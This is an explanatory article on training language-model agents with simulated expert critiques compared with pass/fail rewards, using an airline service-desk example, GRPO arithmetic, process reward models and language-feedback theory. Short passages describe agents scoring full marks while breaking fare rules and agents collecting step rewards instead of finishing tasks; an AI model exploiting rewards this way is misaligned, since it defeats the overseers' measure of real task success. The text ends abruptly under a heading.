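# Simulated expert feedback during training episodes, compared with reward signals alone

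## What is a simulated expert in the loop, and how does it differ from a reward?

A simulated expert in the loop is a language model that plays a subject-matter specialist while another model, the agent, practises a task. It reads what the agent does and writes comments explaining which steps are wrong and why. In the usual training method, a program scores each attempt with a number, called a reward, and a learning algorithm shifts the agent towards the attempts that scored well. Researchers who add a simulated expert hope that its comments will teach the agent faster, or teach it things that a number cannot convey. Whether this works depends a good deal on what counts as teaching.

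### An agent, a task and a score

The agent is a large language model that calls software tools, reads the results and chooses the next call. Its policy, written π(action | situation), is its rule for choosing actions. The policy gives the probability of each possible action, given all the text available to the agent at that moment. It is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish, usually several steps long. A rollout is the ordered record of every action and observation in one episode.

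An airline's service desk is a convenient example because a public benchmark for it exists. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent talks to a customer played by a language model and uses 13 tools on a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent also has the airline's rulebook, called the "fare rules" here because the benchmark's term, "policy", could be confused with the policy π. The software enforces some of the rules and leaves others to the agent. For instance, it returns an error if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile, but it accepts whatever number of bags the agent enters to charge for.

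*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) quotes the benchmark's clause on cancellations. A customer can cancel if she booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, it is a business flight, or she has travel insurance that covers her reason.

Now suppose that a customer wants to cancel an economy ticket because her plans have changed. She bought it five days ago and has no insurance. None of the four conditions holds, so the agent should politely refuse. The agent asks for her reservation number (step 1), looks up the booking (step 2) and calls the cancellation tool (step 3) without comparing the booking with the fare rules. The tool cancels the booking. The agent confirms the cancellation, the customer says goodbye, and the episode ends.

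At this point a verifier runs. This program checks whether the agent completed the task and returns the reward. Yao and colleagues' verifier compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. It also checks that the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, and it multiplies the two results, so the score is 1 only if both checks pass. Here the score is 0 because the booking should still exist and does not. This score is a scalar reward, a single number for an episode (or, in other set-ups, for a step).

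Yao and colleagues note that a score of 1 on their reward may be necessary for a good episode but not sufficient. For example, an agent that returns an order without the customer's explicit consent breaks the rules but can still score 1. Similarly, an agent that never checks the fare rules gets full marks whenever the ticket happens to be a business ticket.

Designers mostly accept this, since such rewards are easy to compute and hard to dispute. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, a manual for connecting a training library to simulated tasks, recommends rewards of this kind, with 1 for success and 0 otherwise, based on the final state instead of the steps that led to it. In its experiments with Wordle and Sudoku, 0/1 rewards gave a cleaner training signal than partial credit.

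### How a number changes the agent

Reward-only training is reinforcement learning in which scalar rewards are the agent's only teaching signal. It is a strong baseline. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, on mathematics, coding and logic problems, using simple rules to compute rewards from the answer and its format. Training at this stage included no worked solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

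DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several rollouts of the same task with one another. The agent attempts the task G times, the verifier scores each rollout, and each rollout i then receives an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of rollout i and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage means that the rollout did better than its siblings. The update raises the probability of the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the actions in rollouts with a negative one, more strongly the larger the advantage. Two brakes keep the agent from moving far in one go: a cap on how much any change in probability can count, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

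If four of 16 rollouts of the cancellation task (the group size DeepSeek used) end in a correct refusal, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one succeeds, it gets +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method: advantages are larger when nearly all the answers in a group are right, or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation is small.

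If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from the task. (A small constant in the denominator keeps the formula from dividing zero by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains.) An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all 16 attempts about 44% of the time.

This calculation doesn't single out step 3. In the standard version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the greeting, the correct look-up and the call that caused the failure all become less likely. The algorithm can still locate the fault statistically over many groups, because greetings appear in both successes and failures, while unchecked cancellations of tickets like this one appear only in failures. But this requires many rollouts, and some of them have to succeed.

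### The same mistake with an expert present

A simulated expert working alongside the agent reads the proposed call at step 3, before the booking system executes it. The expert writes that the agent is about to cancel without having checked the fare rules: this is an economy ticket, five days old and uninsured, and the airline has not cancelled the flight. This text is a critique, which explains what is wrong with a decision and why, and may also include advice on what to do next. If the expert had supplied only the right action, a refusal, without giving a reason, it would have been a correction.

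This is in-episode mentoring because the critique arrives while the episode is still running, when the agent can act on it. The agent reads the fare rules, declines the request, and the verifier returns 1. If the critique came after the tool had run, the ticket and the reward for this episode would be lost, though the critique might still be useful as training material.

The expert has to see the agent's tool calls to comment on them, unlike the benchmark's simulated customer, who sees only the conversation. It may also have privileged information, which the designers give to it and hide from the agent, such as the correct final state of the database. Designers can keep the verifier alongside the expert, which is probably wise, because the verifier's 0 comes from comparing two databases, while the quality of a critique depends on the model that wrote it.

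### From human teachers to language models

The idea of mixing practice with criticism is older than large language models. In 2010 Judah, Roy and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, had ten people teach an agent to command five soldiers against five enemies in the strategy game Wargus. A user watched a recorded battle, scrolled back and forth through it and marked actions as good or bad. The agent then practised on its own. To combine the two sources, the researchers looked for the policy that maximised

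$$J = \lambda U - (1 - \lambda) L$$

where U estimates the reward that the policy would earn, judging from the practice battles, and L measures how far it disagrees with the user's marks. With λ = 1 the agent learns from reward alone, and with λ = 0 from the marks alone. The best balance varied a lot between users, so the program tried eleven values of λ after each round and kept whichever policy performed best.

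With reward alone, the agent did badly, scoring −7.4 on one map and 12.1 on the other after 500 practice battles. The score is the number of hit points the winning side has left, with a minus sign if the agent lost. Nine of the ten users got the agent to 50 or more with human marks and no practice, but only six did with marks and practice together, which is surprising because the combined method uses more information. Judah and colleagues suspect that the conditions of the study were responsible. Users had to sit through the practice periods, most gave the combined system only about half as much advice, and some were frustrated when the agent seemed to ignore their marks after practice. Practice did help when the researchers replayed recorded marks with 100 practice battles. One user's 115 marks produced a score of −96 before practice and 92.6 after it. Another user needed only 33 marks to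 reach 160 on the same map before any practice, so the quality of the teacher mattered too.

These "critiques" were good-or-bad labels without reasons, closer to a score for each action than to a critique in the sense used above. Language models made it easier to provide written critiques. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a large model, Qwen3-235B, critiqued the answers of a much smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, without a human teacher.

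The phrase "simulated experts in the loop" comes from a hackathon for OpenEnv, an open-source framework for building the environments in which agents train. PyTorch's *OpenEnv Hackathon SF* announced the two-day event in March 2026. One sponsor, Snorkel AI, grew out of a university project that asked experts for rules of thumb that software could use to label data, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Spin-Out Snorkel AI Solves a Major Data Problem*. OpenEnv's participant guide lists Snorkel AI's theme, "Simulated Experts-in-the-Loop", under self-improvement, with a $10,000 prize. The theme calls for an environment that simulates interactions with subject-matter experts, "with changing requirements / preferences".

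The last part makes the task harder than in the airline example so far. If a storm closed an airport, the expert might announce halfway through the day that customers may now cancel within 72 hours of booking. An agent that had memorised the 24-hour rule would then be wrong, and so would a verifier that checked against a fixed version of the correct database, unless somebody updated it. The event's general criteria gave 40% of the marks to the novelty of the environment, 30% to storytelling and 20% to signs that training had improved the rewards, so its entries are better read as designs than as tests of whether mentoring works.

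### Sorting feedback

These set-ups differ in when the feedback comes, what form it takes, who gives it, and whether the agent's parameters change as a result.

How an agent can use feedback on a mistake depends on when the feedback arrives. Feedback during the episode can help the agent recover and still complete the task. Feedback between attempts can improve its next try at the same task, and feedback after the last attempt is useful only for training.

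*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) lists what people contribute while an agent learns: evaluative feedback, advice on actions, preferences between actions, and demonstrations. The field it covers developed mostly around robots and games, and the list has no separate item for written accounts of what went wrong. Language models make that a category of its own, so it is more useful to divide feedback into scores, critiques, corrections and demonstrations. A demonstration shows a whole task done well. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a typical use, in which a strong model attempts the tasks, the environment's reward filters out the failures, and a smaller model trains on the remaining attempts. When the smaller model then starts GRPO, its groups contain some successes, which avoids the problem of every attempt in a group scoring zero.

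Feedback can come from a program, a person or a language model. Human feedback came first and is the most expensive. Researchers also study how people teach.

An agent can improve visibly without any change to its parameters, so it is easy to overlook whether they have changed. In a middle case, a system can leave the parameters alone and improve a piece of text that it feeds to the agent every time. Song and colleagues included one such method, Feedback Descent, in their comparison, and how much it helped depended on the task. On the logic puzzle Knights and Knaves it scored 0.055, no better than the untrained model's 0.058, but on the story-writing test LitBench it reached 8.25 out of 10, against 6.83 for reward-only training.

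| Set-up | When | Form | Who | Do parameters change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-only training, as in *DeepSeek-R1* | After the episode | Score | Verifier | Yes |
| Judah and colleagues | Between rounds of practice | Good or bad marks on single actions | Human users | Yes |
| Teacher rollouts, as described by Hugging Face | Before the agent's own practice | Demonstration | Stronger language model | Yes |
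| Song and colleagues | Between two attempts | Critique | Language model | Yes |
| Airline expert, advice only | During the episode | Critique | Language model | No |
| Airline expert, with training | During the episode | Critique | Language model | Yes |

### Help during a task is not yet learning

In the mentored airline episode, the expert commented, the agent read the fare rules, and the verifier returned 1. If nobody trains on this episode, the agent's parameters stay the same, and the critique disappears from its context when the episode ends. The agent will probably make the same unchecked cancellation for the next customer with a five-day-old economy ticket.

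Training on mentored episodes does not automatically fix this. When the expert provides a critique c, the agent chooses from π(action | situation, c), and a reward for that episode makes the good action more likely in situations that contain c. Without the expert, the agent chooses from π(action | situation), which the reward did not directly train. Some of the improvement may carry over, since the same parameters produce both distributions, but how much has to be measured. Training that closes the gap, so that the agent acts without the critique as it did with it, is called internalisation. A no-expert test checks for internalisation by evaluating the agent on unseen tasks with the simulated expert removed.

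Song and colleagues trained an agent that answered a problem, received a critique and answered again, using ordinary GRPO to reward both answers. The second answers improved. They then scored the agent on first answers only, without critiques, and compared it with an agent trained on rewards alone. On Knights and Knaves, the agent trained with critiques scored 0.352 and the reward-only agent 0.373. On a shortest-path puzzle, the scores were 0.384 and 0.385. Across the nine comparisons in their main results, the agent trained with critiques scored higher in four and lower in five, mostly by small margins.

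One of the four was large. On a puzzle called Binary Matrix, training with critiques reached 0.950, compared with 0.125 for reward alone. The untrained model solved this puzzle about once in a thousand tries, so perhaps reward-only training had almost no successes to build on and the critiques supplied the first ones. Help can therefore turn into learning by itself, but it would be unwise to count on it.

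Another experiment by Song and colleagues supports the pessimistic reading for Knights and Knaves. They replaced the critique with a bare statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. Under ordinary GRPO this made little difference to first answers, as expected if the agent used the critiques to revise but learned very little from them. The critiques did contain something to learn, because when the researchers trained the agent to produce its improved second answers from the original question alone, its first-answer score on the same puzzle rose to 0.802. In these experiments the critique came after each complete answer, and an agent that receives comments while making a dozen tool calls may behave differently.

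## What can a critique tell an agent that a reward cannot?

In the experiments by Song and colleagues, critiques helped a great deal on one puzzle and hardly at all on others. There are three usual arguments that a critique adds something to a reward. It contains more information than a pass or a fail, it can identify the step that went wrong, and it can lead the agent to successes that it would rarely reach by itself. The third argument is the strongest, though other methods can also lead the agent to those successes.

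### Counting bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A verifier that returns pass or fail therefore supplies at most one bit per episode, and less if the result is predictable. For an agent that succeeds with probability p, the average is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

If an agent succeeds with probability p, a pass/fail reward gives it an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per attempt. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 but only about 0.14 bits at p = 0.02, because an agent that fails 98% of the time learns little from another failure. The essay *bits per sample* uses this formula to argue that reinforcement learning is efficient only within a narrow band of success rates. Seeing the right answer gives −log₂ p bits, which is about 5.6 bits at p = 0.02 and increases as the task gets harder.

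Suppose one step in a 20-step episode caused the failure, and each step was equally likely to be the cause. Naming the step conveys log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, roughly 30 times what the reward provides. An explanation would add more, but measuring how much would require a list of possible explanations and their probabilities.

However, a message can contain more information than an agent learns from it. A random string of 100 letters contains about 470 bits, but an airline agent would learn nothing about refunds from it. The critique's 4.3 bits are useful only if the critique is true and the agent didn't already know which step was at fault. Even then, the agent still has to turn the knowledge that step 13 ruined this episode into a policy that handles the next customer better.

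*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that containing few bits can be an advantage for a training signal. A demonstration contains many bits, but nothing marks which features matter, so the model has to learn the incidental wording along with the useful structure. With rewards, features that matter correlate with success across rollouts, while the rest cancel out. The researchers tested this by letting only 13 numbers change in a model with about seven billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while training on demonstrations raised it to 83%. With 120 trainable numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%.

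The result may depend partly on the model, since Morris and colleagues note that this model family's original training may have included similar problems. They also tested demonstrations rather than critiques. A good critique might avoid the difficulty they describe because it identifies only the feature that mattered.

Still, their result is a reason to distrust arguments that only count bits. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of adapting models by training a small number of added weights, gives a larger example. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on about 5.3 million episodes, which at one bit each comes to less than a megabyte, and this was enough for the large gain in competition mathematics described earlier. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) proposes that so few bits can suffice because they all concern success at the task, whereas most of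 what a model learns by predicting every word has little to do with it. The essay adds that this works only if the model already succeeds at a reasonable rate. The information argument for critiques is therefore much stronger for an agent that succeeds 2% of the time than for one that succeeds 50% of the time.

### Finding the faulty step

Credit assignment means working out which actions earned the reward. Standard GRPO doesn't do this within a rollout, so one bad step out of 20 counts against the other 19 as well. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) describes the pass/fail reward in programming as a filter on finished programs that doesn't show where or why a program failed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) calls a single score per attempt "a severe credit-assignment bottleneck".

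Comparing enough rollouts can expose a bad step even when only the final outcome is scored. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from final outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from judgements of each step, up to factors that are polynomial in the number of steps. Those factors can still matter, since a quadratic factor on a 20-step task would mean 400 times as many episodes. The theorem also assumes that the training data cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

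*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion for agents that must explore for themselves. It identifies problems that existing algorithms solve efficiently with a reward for every step, but that become fundamentally harder with a reward only for the outcome. Coverage probably reconciles the two results. Statistics can find the faulty step once the rollouts contain both good and bad versions of it, but an agent that always cancels without checking never produces a good version to compare.

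If an agent sometimes checks before cancelling, a critique of the unchecked cancellation reduces the number of training episodes it needs, because the critique immediately identifies a mistake that rewards would eventually reveal over many groups of rollouts.

### Getting the first success

Critiques seem most useful when the agent almost never succeeds. Suppose it succeeds 2% of the time and GRPO compares eight rollouts. The probability that all eight fail is 0.98⁸, or 85%, and such a group gives no gradient for updating the agent's parameters. If critiques raise the success rate to 20%, that probability falls to 0.8⁸, or 17%.

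| Success rate | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Group gives a gradient | Average rollouts per useful group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | about 0% | 15% | 54 |
| 20% | 17% | about 0% | 83% | 10 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% | 8 |
| 98% | about 0% | 85% | 15% | 54 |

*DRIFT* (2026) reports that at least 80% of groups will contain both successes and failures when the success rate is between about 18% and 82%, which matches the arithmetic for groups of eight. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time is just inside this range.

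At a 2% success rate, 93% of the few useful groups contain exactly one successful rollout. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that this makes the update noisy, because all its information about success comes from that one rollout. If the agent happened to apologise twice in that rollout, training also makes double apologies more likely.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between performance and the share of problems on which every rollout failed. This fits the exploration argument but doesn't prove much by itself, because a weaker model will fail every rollout on more problems whatever the cause of its weakness.

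*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight attempts at one problem that failed in different ways. All eight received a reward of zero, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. Four used up their allowance of 8,192 tokens without running any code, and a fifth hit a limit after a single failed call. The other three ran code until they reached the limit of eight turns and settled on an algorithm that kept track of the wrong quantities. Someone reading these attempts would give quite different advice on the first five than on the last three.

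*Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) uses the term "exploration stagnation" for what happens when a model practises only on its own rollouts and stays stuck within what it can already do. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) found something similar with a web-browsing agent. The researchers picked ten tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeded when it sampled actions at random from its policy, but did worse when it always took its most probable action. GRPO raised the success rate by 12 to 22 points in five of six configurations, moving the agent towards better behaviour that was already within its reach.

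Advice can help an agent reach better solutions, as probably happened on Song and colleagues' Binary Matrix puzzle, but other methods can too. The method in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the agent part of a reference solution and lets it finish, and success rises almost steadily with the length of the part supplied. This requires a solution but no critique. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists remedies that need neither. One, DAPO, replaces uninformative groups with fresh samples, which takes a lot of computation at 54 rollouts per useful group and never ends if the true success rate is zero. Another, RL-ZVP, uses the agent's uncertainty about each token to construct a learning signal when all the rewards are equal.

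A low success rate is a good reason to help the agent, but it only partly justifies using critiques to do so. An agent that succeeds with advice may also fail once the advice is removed.

### Rewards for every step

The comparison so far is arguably unfair to rewards, because a reward can be given before the end of an episode. An outcome reward model is trained to predict whether a finished attempt succeeded, while a process reward model scores each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), researchers trained both kinds on mathematics and used each to choose the best of 500 solutions to a problem. The process reward model chose better with every amount of training data they tried.

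Scoring an agent's steps is harder than scoring steps in a proof, because an action is often neither correct nor incorrect. An agent that clicks on the wrong page can usually go back. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, therefore score actions by promise and progress. Promise is the probability of eventual success after taking action a in situation s:

$$Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[\text{final reward} \mid s_t, a_t]$$

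Progress is how much better this is than what the agent could expect before it chose:

$$\text{progress} = Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) - \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t) \, Q^\pi(s_t, a)$$

where the sum averages Q over the actions the agent might take, weighted by how likely it is to take each. If the environment responds predictably and the only reward comes at the end, progress equals the change in promise from one action to the next. (A service desk with a talkative customer satisfies this only approximately.)

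Suppose the airline agent has a 20% chance of handling the request correctly after it looks up the booking. Reading the fare rules raises that chance to 90%, so the progress for that step is +0.7. Cancelling without reading them lowers the chance to zero, so the progress is −0.2. In Xi and colleagues' example, an agent has to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment. Leaving looks like a step backwards, but a good score should not count it as one.

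Their scoring model learns to predict promise, and a second term in its training objective teaches it to predict the change in promise. The step labels come from the agent's own rollouts, not from an expert. The method starts from the final reward and works out how much each earlier step contributed, using the model's current predictions to reduce noise. An older approach restarts the task from every step and counts successes. In their comparison, it used 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens and gave worse results.

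The researchers then used the scoring model to guide a search, in which the agent proposed several actions at each step and kept the highest-scoring ones. With a three-billion-parameter model and the widest search, the agent completed 76% of 100 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 57% using an outcome reward model and 54.5% using a model that scored promise alone. On BabyAI, a set of tasks in a grid world, the scoring model beat the promise-only model by less than a point. The agent made these gains while the scorer was guiding it, much like gains made while an expert is present. Xi and colleagues also used the scores as rewards in training, on BabyAI and a crafting game, and report faster and steadier improvement than with the other reward models.

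Step-by-step rewards carry a danger, because an agent may learn to collect them instead of finishing the task. Potential-based reward shaping avoids this. The designer chooses a function Φ that gives each situation a number for how promising it looks, and changes the reward at each step to

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count a little less (or equally, if γ = 1). When one adds up these bonuses over an episode, discounting each as usual, everything in between cancels and leaves γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), where T is the number of steps. If Φ is zero whenever an episode ends, only −Φ(s_0) remains. That depends on where the agent started and not on what it did, so whichever policy was best before the change is still best after it.

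For the airline, Φ could be 1 from the moment the agent has read the fare rules until the episode ends. With γ = 1, the agent gains 1 when it first reads them and loses 1 at the end, and reading them again earns nothing. If every reading earned a plain bonus of 1, the best policy might be to keep rereading the rules.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents process reward models as a direct application of this guarantee. This seems to overstate the connection, because the guarantee covers only bonuses of this form, and a model's raw scores added to the reward may not have that form. The bonuses also add up to the same total in every rollout of a task, so a version of GRPO that compares only whole-episode totals subtracts them out, and eight failures still look identical. Shaping helps only if the algorithm gives credit to individual steps.

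### What a step score leaves out

A good process reward model removes most of the advantage that critiques have in credit assignment. A score of −0.2 on the cancellation locates the mistake about as well as a critique would, but it leaves out why the cancellation was wrong and what the agent should have done instead.

The agent needs to know the reason for its score to handle the next customer correctly. The score alone is consistent with "never cancel economy tickets", "read the fare rules first" and "this customer is always refused", and the agent would need more examples to tell these apart. A critique that mentions the five-day-old booking and the missing insurance lets the agent tell them apart without more examples. If the airline then extends the cancellation window to 72 hours, an expert can say so, whereas a scoring model trained on old rollouts will keep penalising cancellations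 that are now allowed.

A low score makes the agent less likely to repeat the cancellation, but it doesn't indicate that refusing would have been better. The agent still has to try refusing by chance to find out that it scores well. This also limits how much a scoring model can help with exploration, because if every rollout fails, the promise of every step is zero and the model has nothing to learn. Xi and colleagues got around this by first training their agents on 300 demonstrations.

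### Formal results on language feedback

*LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) defines a setting called learning from language feedback, in which an agent receives an instruction in words, acts, and gets comments in words but no reward. The feedback can describe how well the agent did, explain what was wrong with past behaviour, or suggest what to do in future. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a special case in which the instruction is to maximise the total reward and each comment just states a number. The benchmark has eight groups of tasks, from recommending films to parking a car, and can vary the wording of the feedback so that an agent can't rely on memorised phrases.

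*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) later provided the theory. In its setting, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and reads feedback on it, but never sees the reward. The agent considers a set of hypotheses about the task, each of which determines the reward and feedback for every action, and rules out those that the feedback contradicts. The paper measures the agent's success by its regret, the total reward it has missed by not always choosing the best action.

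The difficulty of the problem depends on a quantity called the transfer eluder dimension. An action in a sequence is independent of the earlier ones if two hypotheses can agree closely with the feedback on all the earlier actions and still differ by more than some tolerance ε about the new action's reward. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of its predecessors, where the tolerance may be ε or any larger value. Roughly, it measures how long the agent can keep receiving feedback and still be wrong about the rewards.

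Xu and colleagues work this out for an agent that must find a hidden chain of L correct steps, with |S| options for each. The last column below applies their formulas, which omit constant factors, to 20 steps with ten options each.

| Feedback | Transfer eluder dimension, at most of order | 20 steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole chain is correct | \|S\|^L | 10²⁰ |
| Which step is the first wrong one | \|S\| × L | 200 |
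| The right version of the first wrong step | L | 20 |
| The whole correct chain | 1 | 1 |

This is the source of the claim that language feedback can be exponentially more efficient than reward. But by far the largest drop in the table comes from knowing the position of the first mistake. That position is a number, so a perfect process reward model could supply it without any text. The table also describes an agent that starts from nothing, whereas a language model that already succeeds 2% of the time would have to try far fewer than 10²⁰ chains.

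A more general result says that feedback is no harder to learn from than reward, provided that it distinguishes between hypotheses at least as well as their rewards do. For their algorithm, HELiX, the researchers prove that regret after T rounds is at most of the order of

$$T^{3/4} \, (\log N)^{1/4} \sqrt{\dim_{TE}}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors in the rest, where N counts the meaningfully different hypotheses and dim_TE is the transfer eluder dimension. Average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, although slowly, with T^(−1/4). Stronger assumptions about the feedback improve the first term to √T.

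These results rest on several assumptions. The true hypothesis has to be among those considered. The agent has to know what rewards each hypothesis implies and be able to judge whether a comment is consistent with it. The feedback also has to be unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis fits the comments at least as well, on average, as any other. The expert can make occasional errors, but systematically misreading the fare rules would break this assumption.

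The setting is also simpler than an airline desk because each action stands alone, with no booking that changes as the agent works. In experiments on Battleship and Minesweeper, HELiX outperformed ordinary step-by-step prompting of the same language model. However, HELiX worked through prompts and did not change the model's parameters, so the comparison does not show what the model would retain after training.

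*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) studies training that updates an agent's parameters so that it learns to imitate how it behaves when it can see the feedback. Existing methods of this kind don't guarantee that each update raises the reward, even if the version with feedback is better on average, and they can miss the delayed consequences of early decisions. More informative feedback therefore doesn't guarantee a better agent unless the training method uses it properly. The paper proposes a method, DistIL, that does guarantee steady improvement.

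### When a critique adds nothing

Some critiques, such as "Your answer was wrong," add no information to a reward of 0. Others repeat what the environment has already reported. If the airline's software has returned an error about a missing payment method, an expert who points out the same problem adds nothing new. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* notes that many tasks with verifiers already produce explanations of this kind, such as the error messages from a crashed program. Its method also outperformed the baselines when the only feedback from the environment was a score, by showing the agent one of its own successful rollouts as feedback on a failed one. If a group of rollouts already contains a success, the agent may be able to learn much of what an expert would say from that success.

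A comment unrelated to the task is useless however long it is, and in Xu and colleagues' theory, random text makes the transfer eluder dimension infinite. An agent also can't use advice that it doesn't understand or has no tool to carry out.

The agent may also have nothing left to learn from a critique. In the web-browsing experiment, none of the 18 training set-ups improved on the starting agent on tasks it had already mastered. The same holds for very simple decisions. If the agent can only cancel or refuse, and knows that one of these must be right, it can infer from a reward of 0 after cancelling that it should refuse.

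## Where do the simulated expert's critiques come from?

A critique helps the airline agent only if it is true and leads to a better action. Whether it does both depends largely on how the designers created the simulated expert. The easiest way is to prompt an existing model. Designers can also give that model facts hidden from the agent, fine-tune a model on examples of good critiques, or train a model by rewarding it when its advice helps.

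| Way of producing critiques | What it needs | What it rewards in a critique |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | A role and the domain's written rules | Nothing, because there is no training |
| Prompted model with privileged information | Test results, a reference solution or grading criteria for each task | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning on reference critiques | Critiques from a stronger or better-informed model | Resemblance to the reference |
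| Reinforcement learning | Tasks with a verifier, and an agent to advise | The agent's success after reading it, sometimes also a correct verdict |

The rows are ordered from least to most expensive to set up, but running costs may not follow the same order. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), pairing the coding agent Qwen3-32B with Claude Opus 4.6 as a prompted expert raised the agent's success rate from 8.8% to 26.8%, but also raised the cost per task from $0.05 to $0.28.

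In all the experiments below, the agent's parameters stay fixed while the expert advises it, so a higher score reflects the expert's help rather than learning.

### A role and a rulebook

For the airline desk, a designer might tell a language model that it is an experienced fares specialist, give it the fare rules and ask it to comment on the agent's work so far. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) used a similar prompt in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* for ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They gave the expert the task, the actions taken, the latest observation and the currently allowed actions. They told it to give a diagnosis and concise advice, but not to issue commands or solve the task itself.

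Experts made this way can help or hurt the agent's performance. On ALFWorld, the agent Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, succeeded in 23.8% of episodes alone. Its success rate fell to 20.2% with a second copy of the same model as its expert, and rose to 30.2% with Kimi K3, a much larger model, as its expert.

A larger expert can also hurt performance. On 20 tasks from the airline part of τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench, the agent Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 74.4% of episodes alone and in 62.5% with Kimi K3 advising it. On 40 retail tasks, the same pairing raised success from 50.3% to 59.7%. When Kimi K3 was the agent and a prompted copy of itself was the expert, its score fell from 38.6% to 30.2% on MuSiQue, a set of questions whose answers combine two to four separate facts.

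Such advice can be wrong. In one airline episode, the customer wanted the cheapest economy trip from Atlanta to Philadelphia, and the agent had priced her existing connection through Chicago at $216. Kimi K3 told the agent to make the change immediately, without asking for further confirmation. The agent booked the wrong flights, because a connection through New York cost $207. In a retail episode, Qwen3-4B as the expert recommended a refund to a Visa card when the customer had paid with a Mastercard.

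Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, found a similar problem on a tax benchmark that supplies a person's details and the complete filing instructions. GPT-4.1 mini calculated the right amount in 64.8% of cases, but accuracy fell to 52.0% when an untrained expert commented on its first attempt and it tried again. The test set had only 25 cases, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the result shows that supplying the complete rules doesn't guarantee good advice.

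Gandhi and colleagues examined the critiques that a small prompted expert, Qwen3-8B, wrote about coding agents. It followed the requested format in 43.4% of its outputs, and 19.3% contained invented commands that had no basis in the agent's work. Of the 354 errors it flagged, 330 were failures to verify the solution. Advice to verify is often sensible, but when an expert gives it nearly every time, its critiques don't depend much on what the agent did.

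### Showing the expert the answers

The same model can write better critiques when it is given privileged information. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Coder write, critique and revise programs for CodeContests, a set of competition problems. They varied what the model saw before it wrote the critique.

| Feedback before the revision | Final programs correct | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
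|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempts) | 7.88% | – | – |
| Critique, no test results | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Raw test results, no critique | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Critique written with test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0% |

All percentages are of the full set of problems. Test results alone helped a little, and asking the model to reason about them first helped considerably more. The zero in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because the test results had already shown which programs were correct.

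At the airline desk, the equivalent would be the correct final state of the database. This is easy to supply if the benchmark already contains it, although somebody had to produce it. A real service desk has no such answer for a new customer. An expert with access to the answer may also give advice that the agent couldn't have justified from the information it had, which can harm training.

Designers can avoid the first problem by using privileged information only to write example critiques. They then train the simulated expert to produce similar critiques without that information.

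### Imitating good critiques

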